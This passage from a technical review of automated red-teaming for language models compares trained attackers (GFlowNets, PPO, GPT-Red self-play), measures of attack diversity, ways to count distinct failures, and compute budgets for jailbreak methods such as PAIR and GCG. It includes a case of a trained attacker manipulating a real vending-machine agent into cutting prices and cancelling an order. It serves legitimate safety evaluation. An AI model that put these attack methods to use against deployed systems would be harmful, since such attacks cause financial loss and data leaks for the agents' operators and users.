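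Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing two messages at a time:

(log [π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

The attacker now only has to learn how much more often to write one message than another. If one message works 90% of the time and another works 80% of the time, it should write the first 1.125 times as often as the second. Kwon and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained attacker ends up with the same probabilities under either loss.

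They trained several attackers against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and drew 1,024 attacks from each. To count distinct attacks, they grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The table gives averages over three trials. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for success | 91.7% | 3 |
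| PPO with a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO succeeded 939 times but used only three distinct attacks. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained on a range of targets, succeeded only about 75 times, but almost every success was distinct. A tester choosing by success rate would have preferred PPO by a wide margin.

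The novelty bonus did much worse in Kwon and colleagues' tests than in Hong and colleagues' own, which measured variety with the same kinds of score that the bonus rewards and so favored it. Kwon and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, on a different target, and may not have tuned it as carefully.

About half of the gain over an ordinary GFlowNet came from a better filter for gibberish rather than from the new loss. The judge gave gibberish moderate harm scores, and without some restriction on the output, both kinds of GFlowNet ended up writing gibberish and found no successful attacks. Ordinary GFlowNets avoid this by staying close to the initial model, and they found 14 distinct attacks in a separate test of each component. Kwon and colleagues instead reject any message whose least likely words are too improbable, and this change alone raised the count to 67. The pairwise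 loss raised it to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121.

The Stable-GFlowNet attacker also lost much of its lead on other targets, which weakens the case for training an attacker once and reusing it. It found 35 distinct attacks on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 31 for Rainbow Teaming. On gpt-oss-20b, it found 90, compared with 78 for an untrained model with a few example attacks in its prompt.

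Even a perfect GFlowNet can concentrate on one weakness, because it samples messages in proportion to their reward, and some weaknesses have many more working messages than others. If one weakness has 1,000 working phrasings, another has ten, and all of them succeed equally often, 99% of the attempts will target the first.

### Retraining the target

Yun and colleagues leave the reward as it is and change the target. At regular intervals, they train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its initial state and start again. In the example, the first attacker may send only the message that works 90% of the time. Once the target has learned to refuse that message, the best one left is the message that works 80% of the time, and after that the third. The successive attackers therefore find all three messages between them, even if each attacker collapses onto a single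 one.

The attackers were GFlowNets with 1.5 billion parameters. To compare this method with an ordinary GFlowNet, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target on each method's attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. The ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on the new method's. The ordinary GFlowNet had missed many attacks that the new method found, but the reverse was rare. Yun and colleagues emphasize that the first rate is more than 400 times the second, but a small change in the second rate would change that ratio a lot, so the 31% is more informative.

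Both methods scored the same number of attempts. Retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes, or about 6%. Variety stopped growing after five rounds. The same procedure also improved PPO with a novelty bonus and a simpler reinforcement-learning method.

In Tava's results, by contrast, a learning target only delayed the narrowing. Tava's target had a short round of training on at most 64 successful attacks at a time, and the attacker kept everything it had learned. Yun and colleagues trained the target on all the attacks collected so far and discarded the attacker's learning each time. Either difference could explain their better outcome, and no experiment has tested them separately.

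Only testers who can retrain the target can use this method, which rules out most outsiders testing a commercial model. Retraining may also create weaknesses that the original model never had, so a tester should run any attacks found after retraining on the original model before reporting them.

### Assigning goals and rewarding neglected strategies

An attacker that chooses its own goals can end up pursuing only the easiest one. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by separating the choice of goals from the attacks. Its method first generates a varied list of goals, then trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given, with an extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. For the support assistant, the list might include revealing the discount code, promising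 a refund that the shop doesn't offer and insulting a customer. An attacker assigned the refund goal gets no reward for revealing the code.

Assigned goals don't stop an attacker from using the same approach for every goal. Tava's attackers had assigned goals, and their attacks on different goals also became more alike. The list of goals can also omit a kind of failure, as a grid can.

Song and colleagues reward variety in strategy. For each goal, their attacker writes a group of attacks, and a judge labels the strategies in every message. An attack that uses only one strategy gets a bonus of −log p, where p is that strategy's share of the group. The bonus is 0.22 for a strategy with an 80% share and 3.0 for one with a 5% share. The program rescales the bonuses within each group before adding them to the reward for success. A second bonus favors attacks whose embeddings differ from those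 of other attacks, which discourages the attacker from reusing a template with a new label.

An attack gets either bonus only if it is effective enough by itself. This fixes the gap in Zhao and colleagues' threshold, because a failed attack gets no bonus for being novel. Song and colleagues tested the rule on 30 goals with five attacks each. Removing it raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered the success rate with one attack per goal from 67% to 41%. The attacker had evidently learned to collect bonuses for unusual messages that didn't work.

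The main comparison was with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. Song and colleagues labeled the successful HarmBench attacks using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies and compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the comparison used equal numbers of successes, a higher success rate can't explain the difference, but the figures also don't show how many strategies each attacker finds with the same resources.

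Variety didn't reduce success in most of these tests. With ten attacks per goal against Claude Opus 4.6 on HarmBench, CoFiBreak succeeded on 52.8% of the goals and SEMA on 24.5%. SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on the benchmark that supplied the training goals, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%. The strategies that worked most often also differed between targets, so an attacker that has settled on the best strategy for one model may miss the main weakness of another. Too much weight on variety did reduce success. With about twice the usual weight, the share of goals on which the attacker succeeded within five attacks fell from 93% to 73%.

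### Self-play against many targets

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its attacker from July 2026, from GPT-5.5 in the largest published training run devoted to safety. Wallace and colleagues turned ordinary agent tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, into tests for prompt injection. In each test, the attacker gets a goal and may change one thing the target will read, such as an email or a file. It can try drafts on the target before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the submitted attack achieves the goal within the rules, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both then learn from the result.

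Wallace and colleagues first tried this with a single target, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers also tended to collapse when trained against targets that didn't learn, and they did worse on unfamiliar targets. This fits Tava's finding that variety falls sooner against a fixed target. The final attacker trained against many targets, including models robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses.

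An early training run with nine fixed targets offers some support for this explanation. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on each target and tried them on the other eight, where they often failed. The attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. But it could still have used just one kind of attack on each target, and a tester usually has only one target. The paper's evidence for variety against a single target is the researchers' own reading of the attacks, with no count of distinct ones.

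The evidence for GPT-Red's strength is better. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. When limited to one attack and given no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still. Training therefore helped beyond what access to the target provided. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

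GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Success on human-designed scenarios can't rule this out, because each scenario determines what the attacker can change and what it has to achieve.

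### Superficial variety

An attacker rewarded for variety will tend to learn the easiest way to earn that reward. Changing names, tone or sentence order is easier than finding a new weakness, and a score based on text may not distinguish the two.

In several of these experiments, attackers trained to vary their messages still repeated themselves. Yun and colleagues found that attackers trained with a novelty bonus or an ordinary GFlowNet wrote messages with widely spread embeddings, but the messages fell into a few categories of harm. In some examples, the ordinary GFlowNet asked for the same kind of private information in different words. In Song and colleagues' tests, an attacker whose only bonus was for using neglected strategies also repeated itself. Its variety score was 0.18, compared with 0.26 when it also earned a second bonus.

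Measures of wording can also miss a real loss of variety. Tava tracked how many three-word sequences attacks on the same goal shared. By that measure, variety stayed within 4% of its starting level in all three runs, while variety in embeddings fell by 30% to 48%. The attacks shared hardly any three-word sequences even at the start, so the score could not reflect that they were becoming more alike in other ways. A bonus based on such a score would have done little to stop the loss of variety.

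Defenders of trained attackers can answer that these are faults of particular rewards, and that testers can check for them with a measure the attacker never trained on. Song and colleagues did this with a list of 397 strategies, separate from the training labels, and the attacker kept its advantage. Yun and colleagues' test is harder to satisfy with superficial changes. A target that has learned to refuse one set of attacks will probably also refuse slight rewordings of them, so the 31% success rate suggests that many of the new attacks differed in substance. However, a small target may learn to refuse certain phrasings while the underlying weakness remains, in which case some rewordings would still succeed and look like new discoveries.

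## What counts as a distinct failure

When a target has learned to refuse one phrasing of an attack but fails on a slightly different one, a tester can count one failure or two. This choice can decide which search looks better, because a search can find many failures of only a few kinds. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the full program found 47 failures across all six of its threat categories. A version that didn't have to cover every category found 44, all in two categories.

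Software testers faced the same problem earlier with fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software and record which ones crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that many inputs can trigger one bug, so one fuzzer can find more crashes than another without finding more bugs. Fuzzers try to correct for this by automatically grouping crashes, for instance by the chain of functions running at the time. *FirmReBugger* (2026) shows that such groupings sometimes undercount bugs and often overcount them, because one bug can crash a program through different chains. *CAFD* (2026) makes a similar objection to counting a neural network's wrong answers, since a single fault can cause many of them.

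### Goal, wording, technique, consequence and cause

Attacks on the support assistant can differ in at least five ways. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as the discount code. The wording is the exact text of the message. The technique is how the message tries to get the assistant to comply, and the same technique can serve many goals. The consequence is what happens, which needn't be what the attacker wanted. For example, an attempt to get a refund might make the assistant reveal another customer's address. The cause is the weakness that let the attack work, and many different techniques can exploit the same weakness.

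*ASPIRE* (2026) measures variety separately for consequences, injection methods and the places where the agent reads the injected text. It counts each combination of the three as a unique vulnerability. The unit of counting also changes how effective a defense looks. Damianakis and Psounis cite *ASPIRE*'s finding that three defenses removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of its unique vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

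Even one of these categories can be hard to apply. According to earlier work that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the median published injection template combines three techniques. If each attack gets only one technique label, that template's other two techniques go unrecorded.

### Five measures applied to two attackers

Suppose two attackers each make the support assistant fail five times. Attacker A uses a single technique, three times to get the discount code and twice to get an unauthorized refund. Attacker B gets the discount code all five times, with a different technique each time.

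Self-BLEU, the measure of overlapping wording that *Texygen* (2018) introduced for testing text generators, builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each attack t in a set V with all the others and averages the results:

self-BLEU(V) = (1/|V|) · Σ BLEU(t, V without t), summed over all t in V.

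The simplest version counts single words. If the messages are equally long and no word appears twice in the same message, the score is the average share of a message's words that also occur in the other messages. For example, Attacker A, who reuses a template, might score 0.80, and Attacker B might score 0.50.

Mean pairwise cosine distance compares embeddings instead of words. If eᵢ is the embedding of attack i and there are n attacks, it is

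D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)], summed over all pairs i < j.

The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This example assumes a cosine of 0.72 for attacks with the same goal and technique, 0.65 if only the goal is the same and 0.35 if only the technique is the same. These values are close to averages that Song and colleagues measured. All ten of Attacker A's pairs share a technique, and four also share a goal, so the mean distance is (4 × 0.28 + 6 × 0.65)/10 = 0.50. Attacker B's pairs share only a goal, so each has a distance of 0.35.

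Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, convert similarities into an effective number of different items. They put the similarities in an n × n matrix, divide it by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score for five attacks ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 5, if they have zero similarity to one another. Attacker A scores 3.1, with eigenvalues of 0.60, 0.23 and three of 0.056. Attacker B scores 2.7, with eigenvalues of 0.72 and four of 0.07.

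The last two measures need categories. If p_k is the share of successes in category k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

It is 0 when all successes fall into one category and highest when they are spread evenly. Full coverage requires only one success per category. The table assumes a taxonomy of ten techniques.

| Measure | Attacker A | Attacker B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |
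| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.35 | A |
| Vendi score | 3.1 | 2.7 | A |
| Entropy over techniques | 0 | 1.61 | B |
| Entropy over goals | 0.67 | 0 | A |
| Coverage of techniques | 10% | 50% | B |

Changing a measure's settings can also reverse a ranking. In Texygen's tests, the generator SeqGAN scored as slightly more repetitive than TextGAN when self-BLEU used sequences of up to two words (0.950 to 0.942), but much less repetitive with sequences of up to five words (0.489 to 0.746). *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse. Self-BLEU remains common in red teaming, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses the single-word version as its main measure of variety for consistency with earlier studies.

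Once a set is fairly varied, mean distance changes little as variety increases. If successes fall evenly into m unrelated groups, the mean distance in a large sample is about 1 − 1/m. Going from four groups to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying either the number of groups, how evenly they were filled or how far apart they were. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score and two other measures tracked all three changes better than mean distance did, and the researchers advise against using mean distance. They also found that results depend on the embedding model. Attacks may behave differently from Wikipedia sentences, but the findings matter here because much of the evidence on mode collapse uses mean distance.

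In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, two of the three training runs ended with the same mean distance between attacks on a goal, 0.143, despite a large difference in how their successes were spread across strategies. A single family of strategies supplied 79% of the final successes in one run, while four families shared nearly all of them in the other.

Entropy and coverage can also give different results. If 100 successes use five techniques 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, coverage is the same as for an even split, but entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.22. Coverage is more useful to a tester who wants a list of different failures, since one example of each is enough to start a repair. Entropy better indicates how much of the budget went into repeats.

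Published diversity scores for the same method can conflict. *OpenRT* (2026), a collection of attack programs, reports a diversity of 0.787 for PAIR and less than 0.001 for Rainbow Teaming, whose prompts it describes as virtually identical across queries. Yet Rainbow Teaming was designed to produce varied attacks, and Kwon and colleagues counted 33 distinct attacks among its successes. The difference could come from the measure, the target or the way each team set up the program, so a diversity score from one study is weak evidence of how the same method will score in another.

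### Embeddings mostly reflect the goal

Attacker A's high mean distance comes from having two goals. Song and colleagues measured the strength of this effect. They took five strategies from one published list and nine from another, and had a language model combine each strategy with 50 harmful requests. They then compared the resulting prompts with two embedding models. The table gives the average similarity of pairs.

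| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same goal and strategy | Same goal only | Same strategy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker can therefore get a high diversity score by using one template on many different requests. The Vendi score has the same problem because it is computed from the same similarities.

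A simple correction is to compare only attacks with the same goal. In the example, Attacker A's mean distance then drops to 0.28, below Attacker B's 0.35. Song and colleagues go further and remove information about the goal from the embeddings before comparing them, as Beutel and colleagues had done earlier. They use LEACE, which takes embeddings labeled by goal and removes the information a linear predictor could use to tell the goals apart. The remaining differences should mostly reflect strategy and framing, although nonlinear traces of the goal can remain.

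When Song and colleagues pooled attacks on all the goals in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this correction lowered the diversity score of an attacker called ADV-LLM from 0.305 to 0.004. Nearly all of its apparent variety had come from differences among the goals. Their own attacker, CoFiBreak, rose from a tie for fifth place among ten attackers to first. This ranking favors CoFiBreak because they had trained it to vary its attacks by a similar corrected measure, but it also came first by uncorrected distance between attacks on the same goal.

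### Success, coverage, variety and realism

*Jailbreak-Zero*, from January 2026, reports several scores because improving one can lower another. Instead of fixed requests, its attacker gets 14 policies, each describing a category of unsafe content, and writes thousands of prompts for each. A prompt succeeds only if the judge marks all five of the target's replies as unsafe. The paper discards successful prompts that share too many two-word sequences with earlier ones, then calculates these scores:

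- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed. This is much stricter than requiring one success.
- Diversity is the average number of topics per policy among up to 1,000 successful prompts, which a program groups by embedding.
- Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. A small language model trained on real prompts calculates the perplexity of each prompt, which is lower for more predictable text. The score is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the attacks.

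The table compares versions of the attacker against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attacker | Coverage | Success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained after removing similar prompts | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successful and realistic prompts | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all of these | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

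Training for success alone raised the success rate but lowered both variety and realism. Removing similar prompts from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points, a small loss for a tester who wants variety. The version trained for everything beat the untrained attacker on all four scores. Telling the untrained attacker, for half of its prompts, to avoid the topic of an earlier success also raised the number of topics, to 225, but lowered coverage to 57% and the success rate to 16.3%.

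Grouping by embedding probably separates attacks by topic more than by technique, given Song and colleagues' results, so an attacker that used one technique on 300 topics could score very well. The number of topics can also stay high while a developer repairs weaknesses. In a test with repeated safety training, the attacker learned from each new version of the target. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, but the number of topics it found had fallen only from 321 to 306.

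### Comparing equal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes will usually have found more kinds of failure, even if its attacks are no more varied. If a success falls into mode k with probability p_k, the expected number of modes among n independent successes is

Σ [1 − (1 − p_k)^n], summed over all modes.

Suppose one mode accounts for 55% of successes and nine others for 5% each. Ten successes expose 4.6 modes on average, and a hundred expose 9.9. Two attackers with the same distribution of successes across modes would therefore seem to differ in breadth by a factor of about two if one had ten successes and the other had a hundred.

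Self-BLEU has the opposite bias, because each attack in a larger set has more texts to overlap with, which makes the set look more repetitive. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) corrects for this by drawing 100 random subsets of the same size k from each attacker's successes and averaging their self-BLEU scores.

Song and colleagues use a similar correction from ecology, called rarefaction, to count strategies. They put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and plot the average number of different strategies after one success, two successes and so on. Comparing attackers at the same number of successes removes the advantage of having more successes. Jailbreak-Zero's limit of 1,000 successes per policy only partly removes that advantage, because a weak attacker may not reach the limit. Some of the gap between its untrained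 and trained attackers could therefore come from sample size.

Equal-sized samples show how varied an attacker's successes are, but a tester on a fixed budget also benefits from more successes. If both attackers in the example used the same budget, the one with a hundred successes found twice as many modes, an advantage that rarefaction would hide. A comparison of search strategies therefore needs the total number of modes found on equal budgets as its main result, and the number in equal-sized samples of successes to help explain it.

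### Circular scores and false discoveries

A search that works through a list of categories tends to do well when the same list measures its coverage. Damianakis and Psounis use one taxonomy, with 34 techniques in six classes, both to guide their attacker and to score the results. They label every attacker's injections by the same procedure, so their own attacker has no advantage in labeling. But a rival gets no credit for discovering a technique missing from the taxonomy. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* likewise uses its six categories both to steer its search and to measure its coverage.

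The defense of this practice is that researchers need a shared list to compare attackers. The successful attacks are also real, whatever list produced them. Circular scoring therefore weakens a claim that one search beats another more than it weakens a claim that a target is vulnerable to 30 techniques. Song and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring with a separate list of strategies, narrower than the seven they trained with. Having people sort the successes without knowing which search produced them or what categories it used would be an even stronger check.

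Two measures can also share a source of error. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses the same embedding model to compute distances and to assign attacks to families. If both measures indicate a loss of variety, that is weaker evidence than agreement between an embedding model and human readers.

Judge errors can distort a count of failure modes much more than they distort a success rate. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 replies, of which 950 are real failures from five modes and 50 are false alarms with nothing in common. The success rate is only slightly too high, but a program that groups the flagged replies by similarity may report 55 modes. A reward for variety can make this worse by training the attacker to look for unusual replies that the judge wrongly flags.

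Jailbreak-Zero's rule that all five replies must be unsafe removes many random errors, but not those the judge makes every time. Ignoring groups with a single member would remove most of the scattered errors, but also the rare failures that a broad search is meant to find. It is better to have a person check one example from every group, starting with the smallest.

### Counting by cause

Developers mainly want to know how many things they have to fix. This suggests treating two attacks as the same failure mode if one repair stops both, regardless of their wording or how a list of techniques would classify them. To apply this definition, a developer could sort successful attacks into provisional groups, repair a separate copy of the target against each group i, and measure F_ij, the share of attacks in group j that still work on that copy. Groups i and j count as one mode if both F_ij and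 F_ji are close to zero.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) ran a version of this test on classifiers. It grouped a classifier's errors by similarity and retrained the classifier on 85% of the errors in one group. Retraining helped with that group much more than with the others, which suggests that the groups had different causes. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the test. In eight of its cases, retraining fixed 56% to 99% of errors in the chosen group and 12% to 28% in the others.

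The separation is less clear for text. In *GIST* (2023), retraining image classifiers on one group of errors brought their accuracy on the other groups to only 6–12%. Retraining two text models brought their accuracy to 83–100% on the chosen group and 8–55% on the others. Either the groups of text errors shared causes, or retraining on almost any errors made these models better in general.

Jailbreaks may share causes to an even greater extent. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) calculated a direction in a model's internal states associated with one type of jailbreak, then subtracted it while the model processed other attacks. Subtracting the direction for one type stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test sets for two models and left fewer than 1% working on two others. It even worked on GCG's unreadable suffixes. If this counts as a repair, many techniques that look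 unrelated belong to a single failure mode.

But a repair can be too broad to identify a cause. A target that refuses every message stops all attacks, which doesn't show that they shared one weakness, so the test must also check that the repaired target still does its ordinary work. Even then, the number of distinct failures depends on which repairs are considered. Removing the discount code from the support assistant's instructions stops every leak of the code, while training the assistant to refuse one kind of message may stop only a few.

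The groups may also not divide into separate classes. Repairing the first weakness might stop attacks on the second, and repairing the second might stop attacks on the third, even though the first and third are independent. Repairs can also have partial effects, so someone has to decide whether a repair that stops 40% of another group's attacks is evidence of a shared cause.

The full test also takes a lot of work. With M groups, k attacks from each and r replies per attack, it requires M repairs and M² · k · r attempts. For 30 groups, ten attacks and ten replies, that is 30 repaired copies and 90,000 attempts. Checking ordinary behavior and repeating the test to rule out chance would add more. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model, so they could only test repairs such as an extra instruction or a filter.

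Comparing two searches takes only two repairs of the target model, one against each search's attacks, as in Yun and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary GFlowNet. This test estimates how much each search missed that the other found. It doesn't require a list of categories, but it also doesn't give the number of failure modes.

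## What counts as an equal budget

Two searches can have equal budgets in one unit and very unequal budgets in another. When Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG in 2023, they ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidate changes at each step. That is 256,000 queries per goal if every candidate counts, 500 if every step counts, and one if only the finished input counts, since that is the only input the target has to answer. PAIR made at most 90 attempts per goal, so GCG's budget was about 2,800 times PAIR's limit by the first count and one-ninetieth of it by the last.

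Budgets can also be compared by running time. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and $0.026 in fees per goal, while GCG took 1.8 hours with its default settings, about 190 times as long. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the conditions differed. PAIR queried models on a provider's servers, whereas GCG needed a data-center GPU to hold the target. The target was Vicuna 13B, which PAIR usually broke early, so PAIR would have run longer against a more resistant model.

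The table shows which strategy each unit tends to favor.

| Unit | Tends to favor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Depth | The attacker's work between attempts is free |
| Tokens | Breadth, trained attackers | Long attacker conversations count in full |
| FLOPs | Breadth, with several replies per input | Each improvement step counts in full |
| Money | Depth if the target is expensive, breadth if it is cheap | Prices differ between models |
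| Elapsed time | Breadth | Independent attempts can run at once |
| Human labor | Random changes, ready-made searches | People have to write templates, categories and rewards |

Money is the least predictable of these units. Suppose one run of a target agent costs 50 cents and one draft from the attacker costs 1 cent. Writing 20 drafts and sending the best raises the cost of an attempt by less than 40%, which is worthwhile if it doubles the chance of success. But if the target is a small chatbot whose replies cost a tenth of a cent, the same 20 drafts cost as much as 200 replies.

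### Calls to the target and calls to the attacker

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring budgets in replies from the target, because every black-box attack needs them, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them. The paper compares 11 published attacks, each given the same number of target calls per goal. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of goals within 5 calls, and best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. So even with an agreed unit, the size of the budget can determine which attack does better.

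This count leaves out the attacker's work, which He and colleagues recorded separately. To reach 60% success on Llama 3.1 8B, a rewriting method called ReNeLLM needed one target call per goal but made 17.5 attacker calls on average. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and made 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM is the better choice if target calls are expensive, and PAIR may be better if attacker calls are. Best-of-N made no attacker calls. The attacker count omits calls to the separate model that checks ReNeLLM's rewrites.

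### The arithmetic of one gradient step

FLOPs measure the compute used by the target, the attacker and the judge in the same unit. For a model with N parameters, the standard approximation is 2N FLOPs per token for a forward pass, which reads or generates text, and 4N per token for the backward pass that computes gradients. This approximation ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text.

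By this approximation, generating a 256-token reply with an 8-billion-parameter model takes

2 × 8 billion × 256 ≈ 4.1 trillion FLOPs.

Now suppose GCG attacks the same model with 512 candidates per step, and each candidate is 100 tokens long, including the opening that GCG wants the target to produce. The gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, or 4.8 trillion FLOPs. Testing the candidates takes

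2 × 8 billion × 100 × 512 ≈ 819 trillion FLOPs.

The whole step therefore uses as much computation as about 200 replies. Almost all of it goes into testing candidates, since computing the gradient takes little more than one reply does. With 128 candidates, a step would use as much as about 51 replies.

Caching lowers these figures. A model can store intermediate results for text it has processed and reuse them when another input begins with the same text. GCG's candidates are identical up to the suffix, so if the shared part is 60 tokens long, each candidate requires processing only 40 new tokens. The compute for a step with 512 candidates then falls to the equivalent of about 81 replies, close to the ratio of 92 that Beyer and colleagues measured.

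Caching also affects how a broad search should spend its compute. Reading a 100-token prompt takes about 0.4 times as much computation as generating the reply. A second reply to the same prompt avoids that expense, but a new variation of the prompt doesn't. Biroli works out the best number of replies per variation, M, by maximizing

R(M) / (r + M).

Here r is the compute needed to read the prompt divided by the compute needed to generate one reply, and R(M) is the negative logarithm of the chance that all M replies to a random variation fail. In Biroli's fitted model, the best M is 2.6 when r is 0.4 and 9.1 when r is 4. A tester who counts FLOPs should therefore draw several replies from each variation, although one is best when counting attempts.

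In tests by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Risk Under Pressure*, which method did better depended on the unit used to measure the budget. They allowed ten steps per goal and compared PAIR with a program that picked at random from eight handwritten templates. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of goals and the templates on 86%, but the templates needed only about two-thirds as much computation to reach 50% success. The templates used less computation than PAIR on every model where both methods reached 50%. GCG, run with 128 candidates, used the most computation wherever it reached 50%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* similarly found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimization-based ones.

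FLOPs are a poor guide to waiting time, however. A GPU can test many candidates at once, but it has to generate a reply one token at a time. A step that takes as much arithmetic as 200 replies can therefore take much less than 200 times as long as one reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect delays, memory limits or how well the work runs in parallel.

### Costs that budgets leave out

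Judging a reply can take more computation than generating it. If an 8-billion-parameter judge reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, goal and reply, it uses 32 trillion FLOPs, nearly eight times as much as the target used to write a 256-token reply. A GCG step without caching then takes as much computation as about 23 judged attempts, instead of 200 unjudged replies. Leaving the judge out of the budget therefore makes broad searches look more efficient than they are, because every reply must be judged, while GCG can compare losses until its final attempt. For the support assistant, a program can judge replies by searching for the discount code, which takes almost no computation.

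Leaving the attacker's tokens out of the budget makes deep searches look more efficient than they are. PAIR's attacker processes its whole conversation again in every round. If every round adds 500 tokens, the attacker processes 3,000 tokens over 3 rounds and 232,500 over 30. Ten times as many rounds therefore require processing 77.5 times as many tokens, although caching can avoid most of the repeated computation.

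Averages that cover only successful runs leave out the queries used in failed runs. Chao and colleagues report 13.7 queries per success for PAIR on Claude 1, but PAIR succeeded on only 3 of 100 goals. Each of the other 97 used the full 90 queries, so dividing all the queries by the three successes gives about 2,900 per success. On Vicuna, where PAIR rarely failed, the same correction raises the figure only from 10 to 22.

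Preparation, such as the automatic tuning in *Claudini*, is also easy to overlook. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) includes the attacker, target and judge in its FLOP count, but notes that a list of ready-made attacks would still register as using no compute. Those attacks were found earlier, often by people.

Attacks can also require repeated human labor. In He and colleagues' tests, a set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on an average of 91% of goals across five targets, without any attacker calls. On three newer models, the same templates succeeded on only 33%, 11% and 11%. The researchers used a different judge for the newer models, but it scored the templates only slightly lower on two of the original targets. Someone would probably have to write new templates for the newer models, and a count of target calls would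 not include that work.

### How many goals repay the training

By the earlier formula, training an attacker saves compute overall once the number of goals exceeds C/(s − a), so the break-even point depends heavily on which search the attacker replaces. Suppose training takes eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, and the trained attacker then needs 0.001 GPU-hours per goal. If the alternative is GCG at 1.8 GPU-hours per goal, the break-even point is about 107 goals.

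If the alternative is PAIR at $0.026 per goal and a GPU-hour costs $2, the same training costs $384 and saves 2.4 cents per goal, so it pays for itself after 16,000 goals. At 100 goals per target, the tester needs 160 targets to break even, compared with 2 in the first case.

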